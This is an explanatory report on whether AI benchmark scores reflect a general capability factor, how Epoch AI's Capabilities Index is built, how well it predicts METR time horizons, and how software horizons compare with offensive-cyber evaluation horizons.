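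Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its main weights are all positive and similar in size, between 0.19 and 0.30, on benchmarks as different as graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, video games and software repair, so a model's position on this component is close to a plain average of its scores. The second component, which mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, is of borderline significance when compared with random data, and the other components are no larger than noise.

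Half is a lower share than one might expect from the median correlation of 0.73, but the two analyses used different sets of benchmarks. The figure of half also depends on estimated scores, because few models have taken every benchmark. Epoch AI included models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than it is, since a model that is unusually bad at an untested skill gets a score based on more typical models.

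### One factor or several?

Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The next year, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor and a smaller one that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing.

Ilić and Gignac had far more data. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They removed near-copies, leaving 591 models, and analysed 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. According to Krakauer, their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Release dates can't explain much of this, because the median model in their larger sample was only 147 days old. But models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) had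 higher general scores, so the factor could partly reflect size.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested that explanation on 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. The average rank correlation between puzzle sets was 0.64, and fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Standard factor analysis of the original scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the explained variance. A new method, which treated size as a cause of ability and used S-shaped curves instead of straight lines, found three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. These corresponded roughly to simple counting and parsing, common-sense understanding, and keeping track of many steps.

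Kearns goes further than the results support in concluding that the general factor in earlier studies is an illusion produced by model size. When Kearns used the S-shaped curves without information about size, the three largest factors had almost the same shares as before (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor broke up mainly because of the curves. All three factors also rose with model size, which means they still had a common cause. After Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the first principal component still accounted for about 49% of the variance, down from 62%.

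The study shows how much the number of factors depends on the method. A linear analysis can make differences in test difficulty look like separate abilities, because small models improve first on easy tests and larger models improve later on hard ones. The three-factor method predicted scores on puzzle sets left out of the analysis slightly better than principal components did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

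### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five of these well-known tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

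Krakauer then removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark's scores. The first component's share fell to 77%, but all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71. On these tests, a model that was unusually good for its release date at one subject was usually unusually good for its release date at the others too. The straight line may not have removed all of the shared trend, since Krakauer's general score rose faster from mid-2024, but an average of 0.71 is too high to dismiss as an effect of release dates.

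The study's title refers to a different comparison, between models from different periods. The table shows the first component's share on four of the tests, excluding GPQA Diamond. It also shows the share that shuffled scores exceed only 5% of the time.

| Release period | Models | First component's share | Exceeded by 5% of shuffled tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | not calculated |
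| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | not calculated |

Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation. On this account, developers all relied on larger models and more data until early 2024, then began to build models for coding, long chains of reasoning and tool use. This is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. The 64% share comes from four models, and shuffled scores from seven models can produce a share at least as high. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few for a statistical test.

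The drop from 92% to 80% is also unreliable. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.90 to 0.73. For a single pair of tests, a difference that large between groups of eight and seven models could easily be chance. The earlier period lasted about twice as long, so more of its correlation comes from general progress. Several of the tests were also close to saturation by 2024, which lowers correlations. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a single growing group, the first component's share on the four tests never fell below 90%.

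Krakauer also argues that models trade one skill for another, because seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were negative after removing the first component. These negative correlations are mostly a mathematical side effect. If the first component is close to a plain average, a model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, that alone makes the average correlation −0.25, and Krakauer measured −0.24. The three positive correlations are more informative. For example, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, which suggests that hard reasoning is partly a separate skill.

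### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts a general factor to practical use by giving each model one capability score. A plain average of benchmark results would be unfair, because models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch AI solves this problem with item response theory, the method from educational testing that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. The equation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

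expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks can be equally difficult but have different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

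| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that have never taken the same test through other models. If model A beats model B on one benchmark and B beats C on another, A probably has a higher capability than C. The calculation uses no release dates or model sizes. It gives a range of plausible capability values for each model. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

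According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index draws on 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. Before fitting the equation, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and corrects for known errors in the questions. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example with different amounts of thinking time, Epoch AI uses only the best one. A model needs at least four usable benchmark scores to get an ECI.

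*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced the method and tested how well one number per model reproduced the data. The dataset had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The equation accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure the equation's fit to the scores used to estimate it, so they don't show how well it would predict a new benchmark.

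### Why a good fit doesn't show a single ability

Ho and colleagues assumed that a single dimension underlies benchmark scores. Their equation gives each model only one capability value, so it produces a single scale whether or not models have a single ability. They say that the assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. A close fit shows that the simplification loses little information about the benchmarks in the data, but several kinds of hidden structure would produce an equally close fit.

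Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, pointed out one of them in 1916. Suppose there are 100 separate abilities, and each test depends on 70 of them chosen at random. Any two tests will have about 49 abilities in common, so their scores will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. Epoch AI found correlations of about that size between benchmarks, but this example involves no general ability. Scores on programming, mathematics and science questions might correlate just because all three require a model to read instructions, remember facts and check its work.

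An outside cause can have the same effect. For example, a well-funded AI developer can buy more computing power, better data and more staff for every skill it wants its models to have.

Some abilities can also be unrelated to a strong general factor. Suppose 18 benchmarks correlate perfectly with one another and two more are unrelated to everything else. The first component accounts for 18/20, or 90%, of the variance, but it doesn't help predict scores on the last two, which could be the tests of hacking and self-replication. This is a practical concern because the general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

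The ADeLe Team, researchers who promote a rival way of measuring AI, cites this lack of coverage as one of its two main objections to factor analysis. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has done this for AI. The team's other objection is that the population of models keeps changing. Factor analysis detects only abilities on which models differ, so an ability that all current models have, or all lack, doesn't appear as a factor. If hacking skill had been near zero in all models until recently, older data would contain no sign of it, however important it later became.

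The ADeLe Team also argues that a theory with only one to three abilities is inconsistent with how uneven models are, brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. But unevenness is evidence against a general factor only when models have different strengths and weaknesses from one another. If every model is good at mathematics and bad at reading clocks, they are all uneven in the same way, and a single number is enough to rank them.

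The team defined 18 abilities in advance, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, rather than inferring them from the scores. It rated how much of each ability every question demands, then used the ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method identified the correctly answered one 73% to 85% of the time across 15 models, even on types of task it had not been fitted to. However, the newest model tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and the questions are text-only and don't require models to act as agents.

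In September 2026, other researchers published a version of the ECI's approach with four axes, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. It predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one axis. METR measures time horizons on agent tasks, so they may be weaker evidence of abilities on the other three axes.

The data for this version also support few firm conclusions. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs of the same calculation gave different axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that new models in a family usually improve on older ones. The test-takers also included groups of people, who find many abstract puzzles easy and graduate science hard, while many models show the reverse. Some of the need for extra axes therefore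 comes from differences between people and AI rather than among models. The axis for older tests partly reflects when the tests were run, because nobody has run the ones that best define it on recent models.

### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores in that world rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all the abilities at once.

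AI systems have developed both narrow and general abilities. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. But when early language models learned to predict ordinary web text, they became better at many language tasks than systems built specifically for those tasks.

Benchmark correlations look much the same in either world, so calculating more of them won't settle the question. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not trained them for. In the deep world, scores on the new test should follow the general factor as closely as scores on familiar tests do, while in the contingent world they should follow it only weakly. But outsiders don't know what developers put in their training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. The choice of tests could also bias the answer, because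 a benchmark on which the best models do badly attracts more attention than one on which they do as well as expected.

In one experiment, researchers gave 61 models the same practice for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, to remove differences in preparation. The models' rankings then agreed much more closely across benchmarks, and a single dimension described almost all of the scores. This suggests that many of the usual disagreements between benchmarks come from what developers chose to train for, and that a more general factor underlies the scores. The result supports the deep explanation, although that factor could still be model size or the amount of training data. Evaluators also have to judge models as developers release them, with unequal preparation.

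Developers spend heavily on specialised training data and practice environments for particular industries. This is some evidence for the contingent world, because the spending would make little sense if improving one general ability were enough. But Epoch AI notes that this training might also improve performance on other tasks, in which case the spending would be compatible with both explanations. The clearest evidence would come from training a model on one skill and measuring whether its other skills change.

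The general factor is probably partly deep and partly contingent. Kearns found that larger models tended to do better on all 19 sets of puzzles, which would not happen if the factor were purely contingent. But size accounted for only 12% of the variation on one set and 52% on another, which is too wide a gap for a purely deep factor.

If the deep explanation is right, a model with a long time horizon is likely to be good at hacking even if its developer never trained it to hack, and the correlation should also hold for dangerous abilities that nobody has tested yet. If the contingent explanation is right, time horizons and hacking scores rise together only while developers keep working on both, and a single company could break the pattern by training a model specifically for cyberattacks.

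## How well does a general capability score predict time horizons and agent evaluations?

If one general ability drives most benchmark results, a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should predict its time horizon before METR measures it. Forecasters have tried this for individual models and used a similar method to forecast scores on tests of hacking and AI research.

### Fitting a line to horizons

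Epoch AI designed the ECI to rise in even steps, so forecasters fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

ln h = a + b × C

Here h is a model's time horizon and C is its ECI. The regression fits a and b by minimizing the squared differences between the measured and predicted logarithms of h. Each additional point of ECI multiplies the predicted horizon by e^b. If b is 0.139, one point adds about 15% and five points double the horizon. A residual on this scale represents the ratio of the measured horizon to the predicted one, so a model whose horizon is twice the prediction has a residual of one doubling, whether the prediction was ten minutes or ten hours.

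Epoch AI describes the five-point figure as a rough correspondence that held when it launched the index. The index accepts only benchmarks scored between 0 and 1, which excludes time horizons, so the relationship isn't circular. In December 2025, Epoch AI used a fit of this kind to predict horizons for three new models. Mordi, who summarised the results for a news site, gives the fit's R² as 0.92 but doesn't say how many models it was based on.

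Alexander Barry, a statistical consultant who later joined Epoch AI, reported an even closer fit in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026). Anthropic calculates its own version of the index and publishes the scores as a chart. Barry read the values off it, regressed the logarithm of METR's horizons on them, and got an R² above 0.99. Barry's text also omits the number of models, so readers don't have the information to judge how easily chance could have produced either R².

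### Why an R² of 0.92 allows errors of a factor of two

R² compares the residuals with the total spread of horizons, and that spread is enormous when the models come from several years. The typical size of a residual is:

residual standard deviation = standard deviation of ln h × √(1 − R²)

GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's of 5.3 hours are 6.5 doublings apart. If the models' horizons were spread evenly across that range on a log scale, their standard deviation would be about 1.9 doublings, and an R² of 0.92 would leave residuals with a standard deviation of 0.53 doublings. Predictions would be off by more than a factor of 1.4 for about a third of models, and by more than a factor of two for about one in 20. If the models spanned only three doublings, the same residuals would give an R² of 0.62.

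An R² of 0.99 over the wider range would mean typical errors of only about 14%. But R² measures how well the line fits the models used to draw it, and the error for a new model can be larger.

### The December 2025 predictions

METR published horizons for all three models within about two months. The table compares Epoch AI's predictions, as Mordi reported them, with METR's first measurements on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

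| Model | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | about 4 hours | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | about 6.6 hours | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | about 5.3 hours | 2.0 |

Two of the three predicted horizons were about half the measured ones, and the predicted order was also wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the longest predicted horizon and the shortest measured one.

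The change of task suite accounts for some of this. The predictions came out before Time Horizon 1.1, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The new suite changed Opus 4.5's horizon much less. METR had first measured it at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, which was already 1.9 times the predicted 2.6 hours. However, the confidence interval for that first measurement ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, which includes the prediction. METR's measurement error could therefore explain much of the gap for Opus 4.5.

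ECI scores also change as Epoch AI adds results. Gemini 3 Pro once scored 154.0, but in Epoch AI's September 2026 table it scores 153.1, just behind GPT-5.2 at 153.3, so part of the ECI ordering now matches the ordering by time horizon. Opus 4.5 is still three points behind Gemini 3 Pro, at 150.0, although METR measured Opus 4.5's time horizon as about a third longer.

### Models that are stronger or weaker at software

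Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clearer exception. METR measured the June 2025 version at 39 minutes on the original suite, compared with 92 minutes for o3 and 80 minutes for Claude Opus 4. In the September table, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an ECI score of 145.8, o3 has 147.1 and Opus 4 has 143.0. At five points per doubling, o3's horizon should have been 18% longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but it was 136% longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's horizon should have been nearly 50% longer than Opus 4's, but it was about half as long, so the predicted ratio between those two models was three times the measured one.

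SWE-bench, which asks models to fix bugs in real programs, gave a better estimate of Gemini 2.5 Pro's time horizon than the ECI did. The model had scored 59.6%, which one online commenter thought corresponded to a horizon of about 50 minutes. Starting from o3's measured horizon, the ECI would have suggested 78 minutes.

Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software index. If five points mean one doubling on both scales, Astra's predicted horizon is 1.3 times as long as Fable 5.1's using the general index, but only two-thirds as long using the software index, a twofold difference. The software index is probably the better guide, given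 METR's choice of tasks.

The residuals also seem to depend on the developer. Opus 4.5 did better than its general score implied, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did worse. This fits Epoch AI's finding of a second component that mostly separates Claude models from the rest. With so few models, the pattern could be due to chance or to the index's choice of benchmarks.

### Predictions from Anthropic's index

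Barry's line predicted a 50% horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR could not have confirmed the second figure, because the longest task in its suite took people 30 hours. Barry therefore also predicted 80% horizons of 2.6 hours for Opus 4.7 and 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, which were short enough for METR to measure.

METR then measured an early version of Mythos Preview. Its 50% horizon was beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, so the prediction of 5.5 hours was too high by a factor of 1.8. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* (2026), Barry objected that the test was unfair because METR had evaluated a version from February or March, whereas Anthropic's score was for the version it launched on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between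 the two versions on some of its cyber evaluations, and Barry thought a similar gap in software ability was plausible. Such a gap would explain the error, but it would also mean that the prediction has not yet been tested on the launched version.

The same post shows how much the predictions depend on the benchmarks behind the index. For the launch of Opus 4.8, Anthropic calculated that model's score from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used before, and the scores of older models shifted too. When Barry refitted the line, the prediction fell by about a sixth for both Mythos Preview (from 40.3 to 33.8 hours) and Opus 4.7 (from 18.8 to 15.4 hours).

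Scores from Anthropic's index can't be used with Epoch AI's five-point rule. According to a third-party profile of Epoch AI, Anthropic's index combines data, mostly from Epoch AI, on about 300 models with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the two sets of data, so a score of 155 on one index may not mean the same as 155 on the other.

### Five points per doubling

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on the ECI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 174, compared with 169 for Astra, the previous leader. GPT-5 has a score of 150 and a measured horizon of 214 minutes. Fable 5.2 is 24 points higher, which makes 4.8 doublings:

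214 minutes × 2^(24/5) ≈ 5,960 minutes ≈ 99 hours

That is about two and a half working weeks. The rule can be checked on models that METR has measured, again starting from GPT-5.

| Model | ECI | Horizon implied by the rule | Measured horizon | Measured ÷ implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 126.2 | 7.9 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 69 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.9 |
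| o3 | 147.1 | 142 minutes | 120 minutes | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 213 minutes | 293 minutes | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 427 minutes | 719 minutes | 1.7 |

The rule overestimates the weakest model's time horizon and underestimates the strongest's, which suggests that a doubling takes fewer than five ECI points. Growth rates suggest the same. The September table comes with an estimate that the best reasoning models gain 14 ECI points a year, and METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is 89 days. Together, these give 3.4 points per doubling. With that figure, Fable 5.2's implied horizon rises from 99 hours to more than 450.

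The number of points per doubling probably isn't constant. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability should lengthen a horizon more in that range than above it. The estimates for Fable 5.2 lie beyond 30 hours, where the relationship is unknown.

The best available check on a recent model supports the slower rule of five points per doubling. Faisal's secondhand account of METR's November update says Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. Five points per doubling implies 50 hours for Astra's current score of 169, and 33 hours for the 166 that Lee reported. At 3.4 points per doubling, the current score would imply almost 170 hours. But "about a working week" is loose and may not refer to a 50% horizon.

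There is less evidence about Anthropic's newest models. In a summary of its pre-release tests, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It relied mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. The judgement fits a large rise in general ability, but it concerns Mythos 5.2, not Fable 5.2, and does not show whether the 99-hour figure is right.

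The score of 174 is uncertain too. The September trend line, extended to the week of Fable 5.2's release, gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. A model exactly on the trend would have an implied horizon of 43 hours, less than half Fable 5.2's. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method since September. Bogaart and colleagues say the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, which changes the implied horizon by about 15%.

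*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticises how the new method handles perfect scores. The ECI's equation never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Epoch AI avoids this by replacing any score above 99.9% with 99.9%. The choice of limit matters because the curve flattens near the top. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, such as ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99.9% requires 11 more points of capability than one of 99%. Other benchmarks dilute this effect, but the strongest models are the most exposed to it because they have the most near-perfect scores.

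Human timings are another source of error. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would by itself widen 99 hours to a range of 43 to about 230 hours. An ECI of 174 is good evidence that Fable 5.2 is more capable than GPT-5 across many benchmarks, but it is poor evidence for any particular time horizon.

### A forecast that changed when one model was added

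In February 2026, a forecaster on an online forum tried to improve on the ECI by choosing benchmarks more relevant to predicting METR's results for the newly released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks to the ECI data, refitted the index to ten tests of agent work or difficult reasoning, and regressed METR's horizons on the new scores. The regression used eight models from 2025 and gave the stronger ones more weight.

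The line fitted GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very well. In this version, Anthropic's models did slightly worse than predicted, and several of OpenAI's did better. Opus 4.5 had done far better than Epoch AI's general index predicted, so at least part of that gap was probably due to the choice of benchmarks.

The new models had few published scores and only one benchmark in common. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. But Opus 4.6 had an extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with the highest difficulty rating in the index. The first forecast therefore put Opus 4.6 far ahead of Codex.

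Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark results, including an even higher score on ARC-AGI-2. Refitting the index with this score lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2, so Opus 4.6 got less credit for its own result. The new forecast put Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of both with a time horizon of 11 hours.

METR's measurements supported the first version. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, while Codex did slightly worse than GPT-5.2. The author had distrusted the high forecast for Opus 4.6, reasonably suspecting that developers publish their most flattering results, and had guessed 8.7 hours. More data made the forecast worse in this case. This is weak evidence about the method in general, but it shows that a prediction for a newly released model can depend on one unusual benchmark score.

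### Forecasting agent benchmarks

Predicting an average across many models is easier than predicting one model's horizon. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested whether a general score helps forecast scores on individual benchmarks. They used 38 language models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones.

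| Predictor | Typical error in benchmark score |
|---|---|
| First principal component of the other benchmarks | 6.8 percentage points |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 8.0 percentage points |
| Training compute | 10.2 percentage points |
| Release date | 14.6 percentage points |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and those votes determine each model's rating, called an Elo score. Predictions from either general measure had little more than half the error of predictions from release date. General ability therefore carries information beyond the shared time trend, at least for ordinary question-and-answer tests.

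To forecast benchmark scores, Pimpale and colleagues had to start from release dates. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, then used an S-shaped curve to convert a predicted rating into a score. In tests on past data, this two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 points for leading models, compared with 12.5 for forecasting scores directly from the date. The S-shaped curve can be fitted to data from every model, instead of just the few that set records.

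They then forecast January 2026 performance on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (a checked set of software repairs), Cybench (capture-the-flag hacking exercises), and RE-Bench (METR's machine learning research problems). One set of forecasts assumed a simple agent, and the other assumed the best publicly known software around each model.

| Benchmark | Forecast with a simple agent | Forecast with the best public agents |
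|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The forecast for software repair was slightly too high. The best-known result before January 2026 was Anthropic's 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, six points below the forecast for the best agents. The Cybench forecast was probably too low. Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the exercises it attempted, although the model had ten tries at each, which raises the score.

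Models also improved at AI research tasks faster than the central forecast. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached METR's human pass mark in at least 86% of its attempts on four of the five RE-Bench problems in METR's suite. That was ten months before the central date but within the interval, which spans almost eight years. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because nearly all their data came from models trained before developers began to rely on long chains of reasoning.

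A general capability score can't fully determine an agent's result, because the result also depends on the software built around the model. In their data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple agent and 62% with the best public software. An evaluator who uses a weak agent could therefore record about half the score that someone else would get with the same model, and improving the capability index would not remove that difference.

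## Do software time horizons predict cyber evaluation results?

Software time horizons and hacking scores have both risen steeply since 2019, so they will correlate strongly in nearly any comparison across several years of models. It is harder to establish whether a model with an unusually long software horizon for its release date is also unusually good at hacking. The most direct test is to measure hacking tasks by how long they take humans, which gives each model a cyber horizon in the same unit as METR's software horizons.

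### Cyber horizons

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a self-funded study by one researcher, applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks. The shortest tasks required a single terminal command, which takes an expert about a second. The longest were capture-the-flag exercises, one of which took the fastest team in a competition 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% cyber horizon of about six minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every five months.

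METR had measured o3's software horizon at 92 minutes, about 15 times its horizon on Peters's hacking tasks. Peters thought the human timings could explain a large part of this gap. The only measured times were "first blood" times, which are how long the first team in a competition took to solve an exercise. Peters used them to anchor AI-assisted estimates for the other exercises. Elite teams racing one another are probably much faster than METR's contractors, so a hacking task would count as shorter than a software task of the same difficulty. Peters also gave each model one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls, which probably prevented some successes on long exercises.

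An agent's cyber horizon depends on whose times it is measured against, because hackers vary so much in skill. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a competition that 8,129 human teams entered alongside AI agents. Fewer than half of the human teams solved any exercise. The best agent finished in the top 10% of all teams, but the researchers measured its cyber horizon against the times of the top 1%. Its horizon would presumably have been longer if they had used the times of average entrants.

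Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, then planned a larger study with professional time estimates, several runs per task and exercises based on vulnerabilities in real software. Lyptus Research, the nonprofit that grew out of this work, published the study in 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, lists 15 models and quotes the main results, which are based on 291 tasks and the judgement of ten professional security testers. Cyber horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, those two horizons are for a budget of two million tokens per task. With ten million tokens, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose to 10.5 hours.

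Lyptus's horizons are far longer than Peters's first results suggest. Peters measured six minutes for o3, which was released in April 2025. Working back from Lyptus's 3.2 hours at one doubling every 5.7 months gives about an hour for a model released that month. Most of that tenfold gap must come from different tasks, timings and budgets, so cyber horizons from different studies can't be compared.

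The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps a third series. Its tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, and AISI timed experts on just over a third of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives horizons for 80% success, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In this set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a cyber horizon of 16 minutes.

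### Model by model

The table compares these cyber horizons with METR's software horizons at the same success rate. METR's agents also have a token limit, and METR checks that it was high enough. The software figure for Sonnet 4.5 is an estimate based on two results. METR measured Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon at 122 and 164 minutes on two evaluation systems, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

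| Model | Software horizon | Cyber horizon | Success rate | Budget in the cyber test | Source of cyber figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | about 6 minutes | 50% | 15 to 25 tool calls | Peters |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 to 41 minutes | 16 minutes | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | AISI |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | slightly under 6.6 hours | 3.1 hours | 50% | 2 million tokens | Clark |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | slightly under 6.6 hours | 10.5 hours | 50% | 10 million tokens | The Decoder |
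| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 3.2 hours | 50% | 2 million tokens | Clark |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3.1 hours (early version) | too long to measure | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | AISI |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex offer the best comparison within one generation, because both came out in February 2026 and Lyptus tested them on the same tasks with the same budget. Opus 4.6's software horizon, as measured by METR, is nearly twice as long as GPT-5.3 Codex's, but its cyber horizon, as measured by Lyptus, is only 3% longer. Using the software horizons to decide which model needed stricter cyber safeguards would have greatly overstated the difference in their measured cyber ability.

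Part of the software gap may not be real. METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 includes the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex. Excluding a few RE-Bench problems and other public tasks also lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to about seven hours, close to that of Codex. The two models may therefore be about equal at software and hacking, with Opus 4.6 better at one kind of machine learning work.

Peters's results from 2025 also disagree with METR's, though only slightly. METR estimated Gemini 2.5 Pro's software horizon at less than half of o3's. Peters found that o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, did slightly better than both at hacking. Peters attributed this to chance, since each model had tried each task only once and few tasks took longer than ten minutes.

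Clark gives cyber horizons for only two models that METR has also measured, and two points always produce a rank correlation of 1 or −1. Combining all the table's rows in one calculation would be worse, because their success rates and timings differ. Lyptus has published its data, so researchers could match its models with METR's. But they would need about 30 models, twice as many as Lyptus tested, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true detrended correlation of 0.5. The existing data can't give a useful detrended correlation between software and cyber horizons, though the correlation would surely be high with the trend left in.

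### Similar growth rates

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for models released since late 2024. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over the same period. At these rates, cyber horizons grow about sixfold a year and software horizons about sevenfold. The difference between the two rates is too small to be meaningful, since leaving out any one model changes AISI's cyber estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

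Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than the cyber trend predicted. AISI has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so AISI can't tell where either model's success rate would begin to fall. It also couldn't say whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

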